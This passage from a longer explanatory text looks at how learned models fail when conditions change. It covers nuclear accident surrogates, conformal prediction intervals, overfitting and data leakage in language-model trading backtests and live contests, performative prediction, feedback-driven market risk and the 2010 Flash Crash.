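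Engineers use simulators such as the Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP) to study severe accidents, in which the reactor core suffers heavy damage. Some studies need tens of thousands of runs, which takes too long. A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of such a simulation. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, built one for the OPR1000, a South Korean reactor type. They used 11,000 MAAP runs of a single accident in which the plant loses the water that cools its pumps and other safety equipment. The researchers kept 1,100 of the runs for testing.

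The surrogate model predicts ten quantities 15 minutes ahead, including pressures, water levels and the temperature of the water or steam leaving the core. It then uses each prediction as an input for the next until it has covered 72 hours, so early errors feed into later ones. The typical error grew from 0.16% of a quantity's range at the first step to 8.3% at the last.

The surrogate followed MAAP closely in a typical scenario, with a median R² of about 0.95. In 3.8% of scenarios R² was negative, so a flat line at each quantity's average would have fitted better. Jeong and colleagues trained four copies of the model from different random starting points, and the copies failed in 30 to 53 of the 1,100 scenarios.

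The surrogate also received data on when pumps stopped and operators took emergency measures, which nobody could know in advance during a real accident. When the researchers held these inputs at their starting values in an earlier version of the model, the median R² fell to −4.68. They did not check the surrogate against another simulator, plant data or experiments, and they recommend it only for offline studies.

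### How a model can estimate its own error

A reliable warning of doubtful predictions would make a model much safer to use, even if the model were no more accurate. One simple way to produce such a warning is to train an ensemble, a group of models that use different samples of the data or different starting points. Wide differences among their predictions suggest that the average is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the average is reliable, because all the models may lack the same data and make the same mistake.

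A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. Kim and Yang used the spread of the trees' predictions to draw intervals meant to contain 80% of the measured values, but the intervals contained only 69%. The test had only about 32 samples, so chance alone could move the result for a correct 80% interval by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The shortfall therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the intervals were too narrow.

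Split conformal prediction uses the model's actual errors on cases held back from training. With 99 such cases, which statisticians call calibration cases, it produces a 90% interval as follows:

1. Train the model without the 99 calibration cases.
2. Use it to predict each of them, and record the size of each error, |*y* − *ŷ*|, where *ŷ* is the prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Call it *q*.
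4. For a new case, report the interval from *ŷ* − *q* to *ŷ* + *q*.

If *q* is 3 degrees and the model predicts a bearing temperature of 70 degrees, the interval runs from 67 to 73.

Adding the new case's unknown error to the 99 calibration errors makes 100. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than *q*. For *n* calibration cases, the rank to use is (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. The argument holds even if the errors do not follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

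Very high confidence takes many more cases, which matters for anyone who has to show that a failure is very rare. A 99% interval based on 99 cases uses the largest error among them, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999 cases.

The phrase "of the same kind" refers to a formal assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change the probability of the whole set. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne, 2026) explains that new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A distribution shift breaks this assumption and removes the guarantee. For the same reason, if an interval is calibrated on MAAP runs, its guarantee applies only to what MAAP would calculate, not to a real reactor.

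When its assumption holds, the method achieves roughly the intended coverage. Kim and Yang's conformal intervals contained 84% of the test values against a target of 80%, but they were on average more than twice as wide as those from the forest's own spread. Cazzola and colleagues calibrated on 300 measurements of critical heat flux and covered 93.1% of the test cases against a target of 95%. They attribute the shortfall to giving every prediction an interval of the same width. It could also be chance, because coverage commonly varies by more than a percentage point with 300 calibration cases.

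### When average coverage hides a dangerous group

Even without any shift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 predictions, of which 980 are routine and 20 concern dangerous conditions. The 90% intervals should contain the true value in about 900 cases, but those could include 894 of the routine cases (91%) and only 6 of the dangerous ones (30%).

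Nichols and colleagues found a milder version of this in a nuclear data model that predicts how self-shielding changes the chance that neutrons react with the fuel. Self-shielding occurs when a material absorbs neutrons of certain energies so strongly that few reach its interior. The model's intervals contained the true value more often than the target rate where shielding was weak, and less often where it was strong. Strong shielding was harder to predict, though it is not dangerous in itself.

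One remedy is to give harder cases wider intervals. Developers train a second model to estimate the likely size of the error, *u*, and divide each calibration error by its *u* before ranking. The interval for a new case then runs from *ŷ* − *qu* to *ŷ* + *qu*. When Cazzola and colleagues tried this for critical heat flux, coverage rose to 96.9%, and the intervals became narrower on average because easy cases no longer had the same width as hard ones. In Nichols and colleagues' tests, scaling recovered only part of the missing coverage where shielding was strong. The second model may also underestimate the difficulty of hard cases if it has few of them to learn from.

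Another remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which restores the guarantee within the group. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval. The method worked for Nichols and colleagues, who had 1,500 calibration samples with 2,880 predictions each. Kim and Yang had about 31 calibration samples across all groups.

Engineers must also be able to assign a case to its group before they know the outcome. If they had sorted steels by predicted swelling, the steel predicted to swell by 4.5% but measured at 17.9% would have gone into the low-swelling group, and its prediction interval would have been based on errors for much safer samples.

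Kim and Yang suggest that calibrated intervals could replace overly cautious design curves and let plants keep core components for longer. That seems premature with so few measurements of severe swelling. Plants would be reducing their safety margins because of a guarantee that holds on average and is weakest for the components that swell most.

### Hybrids, refusals and retraining

Many nuclear engineers would reply that nobody should use a purely data-driven model in the first place. A hybrid starts from an established physical formula or table and uses machine learning only to correct it. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) writes this as

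prediction = *ŷ* + *r̂*,

where *ŷ* is the estimate from the established method and *r̂* is the learned correction. The correction is often easier to learn than the whole relation, because the established method already describes part of it.

The best overall model on Furlong and colleagues' rod bundles was a hybrid of this kind, built on the standard look-up table. But a hybrid's accuracy depends on its physical base. In the tube tests, models that used only local conditions had an average error of 13.8% without a physical base and 12.7% with the look-up table. With the Bowring correlation, an older formula, the error was 14.7%, slightly worse than with no physical base. The learned correction can also fail outside its training data, and may then make a reasonable physical estimate less accurate.

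Expert knowledge can also improve fault prediction. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a real-world case study of predicting failures in nuclear equipment. Using data alone gave an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures the model catches, of 56% with 3 hours' warning. Adding expert knowledge gave 93% with 24 hours' warning. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because a failure is more likely to fall within a 24-hour window than a 3-hour one, and F1 tends to rise as events become more common. Experts' knowledge also comes from faults they understand, so it probably helps least with a kind of failure nobody has met before.

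A more cautious approach is for a model to give no answer outside the range in which its developers have tested it. Jeong and colleagues tried this with their accident surrogate by measuring how far each predicted accident lay from the training data, allowing for how the ten quantities normally vary together. They accepted the prediction if the average distance was below a threshold, and otherwise called for a full MAAP run.

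The rule accepted about 37% of scenarios, and none of those had a negative R² in any of the four copies of the model. However, 8.8% of the accepted predictions failed a check on core temperature. A prediction failed if its peak was wrong by more than 100 degrees, if it crossed a critical temperature more than an hour too early or late, or if only one of the two calculations crossed that temperature. The researchers chose the threshold using the same test scenarios, so the rule may do less well on new ones.

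A more basic weakness of the distance rule is that it checks the surrogate's own predictions, and a wrong prediction can still resemble the training data. Input checks also cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs if the inputs look normal. When the model refuses to make a prediction, its users need an alternative. An engineer planning for accidents can wait for full simulations of the 63% of scenarios that need them, but operators in the middle of an accident may not be able to wait. They would have to rely on their procedures and on limits that do not depend on the model.

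Developers can also retrain a model when new data arrive. For future work, Kim and Yang propose active learning, in which researchers choose the next experiments where the model is least certain. This suits void swelling and critical heat flux, because laboratories can make the missing measurements with enough funding. It helps much less with severe accidents, because more simulator runs can fill gaps in the range of scenarios but will repeat the simulator's errors.

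A retrained model may also fail in different conditions than the original did. Jeong and colleagues trained four copies of the same design on the same scenarios, and the worst copy failed in nearly twice as many test scenarios as the best. An operator who retrains a model therefore has to test it again, including on the rare conditions for which test data are hardest to find.

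## Market forecasts that hold only in past data

Many trading models that do well in a backtest, which is a test on past prices, lose money in use, partly because backtests are so quick to run. Traders can test a new model on decades of recorded prices in a few minutes, whereas researchers who model reactor accidents have few real cases to test their models on.

There are three common reasons a market forecast holds only in past data. Developers may have tried so many versions of a model that one fitted the past by luck (overfitting). The model may have had access to information from after the test date (leakage). Or it may have found a real pattern that later disappeared, a form of distribution shift.

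These faults show up at different times. An overfitted model usually fails on any data its developers did not search, whether older or newer. A model that benefited from leakage gets worse after the date its training data ends. A real pattern can earn money for years before it fades.

### The best of 1,000 useless strategies

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − safe return) / standard deviation of returns.

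The safe return is what government debt pays, and the standard deviation measures how widely returns vary around their average. A strategy that returns 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 if government debt pays 3%.

A ratio measured over a few years is only an estimate. Suppose a strategy is useless, so its true ratio is zero, and its returns are independent and follow a bell curve. Its annual ratio measured over *y* years will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. For five years that is 0.45, so about one in six such strategies will show a ratio above 0.45.

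Developers rarely test just one strategy, and they keep the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the ratio to expect from the best of *N* independent strategies with no skill:

expected best ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of outcomes fall. For 1,000 strategies, the two *Z*⁻¹ values are 3.09 and 3.38, and the expression in square brackets comes to 3.26. Multiplying this by 0.447 for five years of data gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of about 1.46.

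A single useless strategy would do that well only about once in 1,800 tests, so an investor who sees the winner but doesn't know about the other 999 strategies will find it very convincing.

A search can easily reach 1,000 trials. One popular rule is to own a share whenever its average price over the last *m* days is above its average over the last *n* days, where *n* is larger. Trying 20 values of *m* with 50 values of *n* makes 1,000 versions. Many of these would trade on nearly the same days, so they count as fewer than 1,000 independent trials. But a much smaller search is enough to mislead. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, 45 independent trials produce an expected best ratio of 1.

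A fund that believes its strategy has a ratio of 1.5 expects to earn less than the safe return in about one year in 15. If the true ratio is zero, that will happen in about half of all years. The fund may also borrow more because the strategy looks so reliable. If the strategy's returns have a standard deviation of 10%, the fund would expect a 10% fall to be very rare, but with a true ratio of zero, such a fall is an ordinary bad year. A fund that had borrowed as heavily as the one described earlier would lose half its own money in that fall.

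Holding back some of the data for testing gives only limited protection. If developers choose a strategy using prices from 2015 to 2020 and test it once on prices from 2021 to 2025, the test is fair. But if the strategy fails, they will be tempted to pick another and test it on the same later years. If a useless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, testing 20 of them produces one pass on average. The developers' ideas may also have been influenced by what they already knew about the held-back years.

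### Models that have read the answers

Leakage is an old problem in backtesting. A common example is testing a strategy on the companies that are in a share index today. Most of these companies did well, and the test omits those that went bankrupt.

Language models have made the problem much harder to avoid, because they learn from text that includes accounts of past market moves. A model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 may already have read about that month's crash. Removing later prices from its inputs does not help, because the model retains what it learned in training.

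In *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five published trading programs that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The programs traded shares in the Nasdaq-100 index from April to September 2021 and in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the programs' returns were 50 to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62% lower.

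This is consistent with leakage, but the comparison uses only one period on each side of the cutoff. Different shares can do well in two periods with the same overall rise, so some of the drop may come from changed market relationships or from chance. Li and colleagues write that returns collapsed to "a statistical zero", which is hard to reconcile with programs that kept between 28 and 50% of their earlier returns. They also have an interest in the result, since they propose their own trading method.

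The researchers' other experiments make leakage more plausible. In one, they asked three language models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as NVIDIA's closing price on a given day. The models scored 85% on the price questions, where full marks required an answer within 1% of the true price. In another, they changed the news, prices and indicators given to the five programs, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some may have stayed the same for good reasons, but a forecast that rarely responds to its inputs is of little use when conditions change.

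The most direct evidence comes from two small models whose extra training data the researchers controlled. They trained both models on market data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of that data. The extra training raised accuracy on this test from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. It lowered accuracy by about a fifth on data that neither model had seen, so a developer who looked only at the first test would have chosen the worse forecaster.

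### Twenty years instead of six months

Many published tests of language-model traders are also very short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one that covered three shares for three months and another that covered five shares for six months. The paper introduces a longer backtest, FINSABER, which runs from 2004 to 2024, deducts broker's commissions and includes companies that later left the stock market.

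The developers of a trading program called FinMem reported that it gained 62% on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023. A later repeat of the test produced gains of 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. Both beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%, but the size of the gain clearly depended on details of the set-up.

The advantage disappeared in tests covering two decades and many more shares. The table gives average yearly returns and Sharpe ratios for shares chosen at random and for shares chosen by how much they had recently risen. ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts prices from past prices.

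| Strategy | Random shares: return | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Recent risers: return | Recent risers: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent, the other language-model program, had the highest return on stocks that had recently risen, but its returns swung so widely that its Sharpe ratio was far below that of buy and hold. Neither program earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained. FinMem also traded so often that commissions took a share five to nine times as large as FinAgent's.

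FINSABER does not remove leakage, since the language models' training data probably covered much of the test period. That should have helped the models, which makes their poor results more convincing. Yet the programs in *Profit Mirage*, including FinMem and FinAgent, did well before the cutoff. A likely explanation is that the Nasdaq-100 contains famous companies that journalists write about constantly, whereas a random selection from 20 years of shares includes many about which a model would have memorised little.

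### Live trading

Testing models on live prices rules out leakage because those prices did not exist when the models were trained. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models live prices and news for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. The models divided one imaginary portfolio among cash and shares in 15 large American companies, and another among bets on Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events. The test did not simulate how an exchange would fill the models' orders, and it assumed that their trades did not move prices.

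All 21 models made money on shares, with gains of 1.8 to 6.3%. On the prediction market Polymarket, 17 of them lost money, and the worst lost 58%. Success in one market did not predict success in the other, so the share results are weak evidence of general trading skill. The models could only buy shares or hold cash, so the simplest explanation for all 21 gaining is that the shares went up.

Yu and colleagues also recalculated the results as if each model had acted on decisions several days old. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%. For shares, it made little difference, and a two-day delay slightly improved returns. They conclude that the models were not guessing at random, but the evidence for shares is thin, because the timing of a forecast adds nothing if it works as well two days late.

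GPT-4.1 had the best result in shares, an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.64. The test lasted 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, so the measured ratio of a strategy with no skill would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. For 21 independent strategies with no skill, the formula of Bailey and colleagues gives an expected best ratio of about 4.3. That threshold is too high here because the models held many of the same shares and were far from independent, but 2.64 over 50 days is still weak evidence of skill.

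Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, used real money. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. They paid real fees and could borrow to enlarge their bets. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
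| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the six models lost about 30% of their money. A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled theirs. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compares the models' returns at that point with a simulation of random trading that used similar borrowing and traded about as often. Random trading matched the leading model in about 10% of runs. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would match it is about 47%. Qwen and DeepSeek lost most of their gains within days, so anyone who had backed them because of their lead would have lost money.

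In Nof1's second round, eight models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. Four of the six profits belonged to one model, Grok 4.20, which gained 12% on average, according to a post by Nof1's founder quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). Four profits suggest skill more strongly than one would, but the contests seem to have covered the same two weeks, so one lucky view of technology shares could have produced all four.

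Contests this short cannot identify a good trader. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be excellent over the long run, needs about four years before its expected result is two standard deviations above zero, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 16. Over two weeks, the measured annualized ratio has a standard deviation of about 5, far larger than any realistic true ratio. Nof1 itself acknowledges the small samples and short period in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, and warns that early successes may be luck.

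Nobody can rerun a live contest under the same conditions. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that language models can make drastically different trades from one run to the next, even with settings meant to make their answers repeatable. Contest results also depend on the software that turns a model into a trading agent. In the live trials of *When Agents Trade* (2025), that software affected results more than the choice of model did.

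AI may still be able to trade profitably. Public results may understate what the best private systems can do, because the contests gave models much less data than a large hedge fund has, and a firm with a profitable model has a strong incentive to keep it secret. Public results are still a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a large backtested profit from a public language model.

### Patterns that stop working

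Even a forecast that was right for good reasons can stop working. In pairs trading, an investor finds two shares whose prices normally move together. When a gap opens between them, the investor buys the cheaper share, bets against the other, and waits for the gap to close. An early study tested this strategy on 40 years of daily prices. The FINSABER paper recounts that later researchers extended the data to 48 years and found that the profits had declined.

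Competition is one reason market forecasts can hold only in past data. If many traders buy the cheaper of two shares as soon as a price gap opens, the gap closes before most of them can profit, so a forecast's success can help to make it wrong. A rule in a reactor model does not fail in this way, because the boiling point of water does not depend on how many engineers know the formula.

Market conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the strategy. FINSABER grouped calendar years by how the American market moved. In years when it rose by at least 20%, FinMem had a Sharpe ratio of −0.19, compared with 0.61 for buy and hold. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.97 and −0.28. FinMem held too little stock when prices rose and too much when they fell. The second comparison rests on very few years because falls that large are rare, but a heavily indebted fund is most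 likely to fail in such years.

### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, used models to estimate what houses would sell for, bought many houses based on those estimates and tried to resell them at a profit. It closed this business in 2021 after heavy losses.

A company can lose money this way even if its forecasts are right on average, so the losses don't prove that the forecasts were too high. In an invented example, a company forecasts that each of many similar houses will resell for $400,000, when half will really fetch $380,000 and half $420,000. It offers $380,000 for each and spends $15,000 on repairs and fees, so it expects to make $5,000 a house.

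Owners know things about their houses that are not in the model's data. Suppose 80% of owners of the worse houses accept the offer, but only 20% of owners of the better ones do. The houses the company buys are then worth $388,000 on average, and it loses an average of $7,000 on each. Economists call this adverse selection. A backtest on all past sales would miss it, because those sales include houses whose owners would have refused the offer.

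The whole market may also weaken between purchase and resale. That would affect every house at once, so buying more houses would increase the loss instead of averaging it out.

Managers decide how much margin to leave for both problems. In the example, an offer of $370,000 would have turned the loss into a profit of $3,000 a house if the same owners had accepted, though fewer probably would have. A company that wants to grow quickly has a reason to offer more. A company can also buy a few hundred houses and wait for the resales before it buys thousands.

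Zillow's losses alone cannot show how much of the fault lay in the forecasts and how much in the bids. But management decided how many houses to risk money on, so, much as at JPMorgan, bad estimates can explain why individual trades lost money but not why the company made so many.

### What later data and corrections can do

The most reliable remedy for both overfitting and leakage is an out-of-time test, which uses only data from after the developers fixed the strategy and the model's training ended. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results for the next six months, whatever they were. This kept them from adjusting the strategy to fit the test data. But the standard deviation of a Sharpe ratio over six months is about 1.4, so such a test can expose a very bad strategy more easily than confirm a good one.

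Corrections for multiple trials make better use of old data. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false success by the number of trials. On five years of data, a strategy tested alone needs a Sharpe ratio of about 0.74 to keep that chance at 5%. The best of 1,000 strategies needs about 1.74, so a ratio of 1.46 would fail. Harvey (2013) and Yan Liu developed a related method that reduces a reported ratio according to the number of tests behind it. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) also corrects for returns that do not follow a bell curve, which matters for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal.

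All these corrections need an accurate count of the trials, which developers rarely report. Counting may be impossible when a language model proposes a rule from its training data, because other people may have tested thousands of alternatives on the same price history before anyone wrote about the one that performed best. The corrections also don't fix leakage or show whether a real pattern will last.

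Four years of live results would be reasonable evidence for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, but few developers leave a language model unchanged for that long. Newer versions replaced GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the weeks between Alpha Arena's first season and its second round. A firm that uses such a model will therefore usually have to trade before it knows whether the forecasts work, and it is safest to do so with little money and no borrowing.

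## Predictions that move the market they predict

A firm that trades on its forecasts changes the prices it forecasts, though usually by too little to notice. Feedback is the effect that acting on a prediction has on the thing predicted. A forecast that reactor coolant will overheat affects the temperature only if an operator or a control system responds, and they normally respond by cooling the water. Traders, by contrast, usually respond to a forecast of falling prices by selling, which lowers prices, so if enough of them believe the forecast, they help to cause the fall.

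### Forecasts that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records will seem to confirm its judgement.

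Suppose bad news alone would lower a share price by 2%, and selling by users of a popular model adds half the fall that the model forecasts. A forecast of 2% then leads to a fall of 3%. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 3% when similar news arrives, and the price falls by 3.5%. With further rounds, the forecast and the fall both approach 4%, where they match and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

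The model is now stable and its forecast is exactly right, but the share falls twice as far as it would have without the model. Feedback can also hide a mistake. If selling adds a fall equal to 80% of the one forecast, a false forecast of a 5% fall on a day with no bad news produces a 4% fall, so an error of five points looks like an error of one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no practical test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

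The forecast with the smallest average error can be less well calibrated than another. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising tomorrow, plus one-fifth of a percentage point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because publishing it makes the true chance 62.5%. But by Perdomo and colleagues' formula, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 66.7%. Publishing that forecast raises the true chance only to 63.3%, so the forecast is too high. It also makes the outcome slightly less uncertain, which reduces the average squared error by more than the miscalibration adds.

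Sometimes no stable forecast exists, however much data the model has. Suppose a central bank rescues a troubled bank whenever a model predicts at least a 50% chance of a run, and depositors always run if no rescue comes. A high forecast prevents the run, so retraining lowers the forecast. The central bank then doesn't step in, depositors run, and the next retraining raises the forecast again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the share example, each 1% fall in the forecast must trigger selling that lowers the price by less than a further 1%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to many more situations, using algorithms that learn continuously and do nearly as well as the best fixed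 model chosen in hindsight. But these results concern how accurately the model predicts the outcomes it helps to create, which may include a deeper fall.

Maintenance models at nuclear plants can have the opposite problem. If a model correctly predicts that a bearing will fail and staff replace it in time, the plant's records show an alarm with no failure after it. Developers who retrain the model on those records without marking the replacement may teach it that the warning signs are harmless.

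### Risk from inside the market

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) defines endogenous risk as risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself, while exogenous risk comes from outside the system. Danielsson and Shin say conventional risk models treat trading like roulette, where a gambler's bets do not affect the wheel. They compare trading in a crisis to poker, because the result depends on what other players do.

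The main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently on its opening day in June 2000. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and the engineers apparently expected the pushes of thousands of pedestrians to cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the swaying grew only slightly with each extra person up to 156, then increased sharply when ten more joined.

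In the stock market crash of October 1987, funds that used portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting losses, sold mechanically. Under its rules, which did not use AI, funds were meant to sell shares as prices fell and buy them as prices rose. Funds managed about $100 billion this way, or around 3% of the market's value. Prices fell by about 10% from Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October. The rules required about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, so they had a large backlog of sales to make when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash.

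The rules assumed that a fund could always sell at close to the current price. That is reasonable for one small fund, and Danielsson and Shin expect little feedback when a trader is small or active traders hold diverse positions. The assumption fails when many traders use similar rules. Treating risk as unaffected by traders' own actions does little harm in normal conditions, so a backtest on calm years may not reveal the problem.

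### A simple model of amplification

Suppose each 1% fall in price triggers sales that cause a further fall of *g*%. An initial shock of *s*% then causes a second fall of *gs*%, a third of *g*²*s*%, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

*s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *g*).

| *g* | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

At *g* = 1, each round is as large as the last, and above 1 each round is larger. In both cases, the fall continues until other buyers arrive or the forced sellers have nothing left to sell. The same arithmetic applies to the share example above, where selling added half of the forecast fall and a 2% shock became a 4% fall.

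The value of *g* depends on how much people have to sell after a 1% fall and how far those sales move the price. Funds like the one described earlier, which may hold at most five times their own money, must sell about 4% of their original holdings after a 1% fall. If these funds together own $1 billion of a security, they must sell about $40 million of it. If that lowers the price by 0.5%, *g* is 0.5. If half of the waiting buyers cancel their orders, the same sales might lower the price by 1%, raising *g* to 1.

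A market can therefore become unstable within minutes even if nobody has borrowed more. When *g* is near 1, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the predicted outcome. For example, raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final fall. The model is crude because it holds *g* constant, while in a real market *g* rises as buyers leave and falls as bargain hunters arrive.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012) argue in *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices* that this kind of feedback can make extreme price moves common even if the outside shocks follow a bell curve. A risk model that describes those shocks well could still badly underestimate losses.

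Reactors have physical feedback too, but in common water-cooled designs it mostly dampens disturbances. When the fuel gets hotter, the chain reaction slows, so *g* is negative. At *g* = −0.5, a 2% disturbance shrinks to about 1.3%. Engineers can choose a reactor design for this property, but nobody designs the mix of traders in a market.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets.

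Worries about European government debt had unsettled traders all day. Much of the crash took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting to be filled for E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a large fund manager began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Officials confirmed that the seller was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

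The selling program aimed to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. This fixed rule did not use AI, but it relied on an implicit prediction that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

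High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster.

With few other buyers left, high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Under a rule to sell 9% of trading volume, that much trading would call for selling about 2,400 more. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

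At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The fall had already spread to shares, because traders who bought cheap E-Minis sold shares or index funds against them. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop after large price moves. Their staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price, including small investors' stop-loss orders, then met placeholder quotes far from the normal price. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

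Even so, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled the roughly 20,000 trades that were at least 60% away from those prices. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the main indices closed about 3% down.

### The dispute over the cause

The large sale alone cannot explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the five-second pause and about 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising. In the simple model, the pressure to sell continued, but *g* was much lower once buyers returned. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were cutting their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, so over half of that selling came from outside the program. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in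 *Crash Cart*).

The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-Mini over four days. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and found that the relation between prices and these traders' holdings did not change during the crash.

Their conclusions became milder over time. In a draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the traders had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the article published in the *Journal of Finance*, they emphasise the traders' unchanged trading pattern and draw no causal conclusions from it.

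These traders could have worsened the fall without changing their pattern, because selling a holding within minutes is harmless when other buyers are waiting but can amplify a fall when they are not. The study is also weak independent support for the official report, because the report's staff drew on the study's first version and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

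Kirilenko and colleagues list several other explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs in the hours before the crash that trading had become unusually risky for the firms that stand ready to buy and sell. The data company Nanex argued that the large seller never placed orders that would trade immediately, which would make it less responsible for pushing the price down, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do. These explanations shift some of the blame, but none rules out feedback between falling prices and disappearing buyers.

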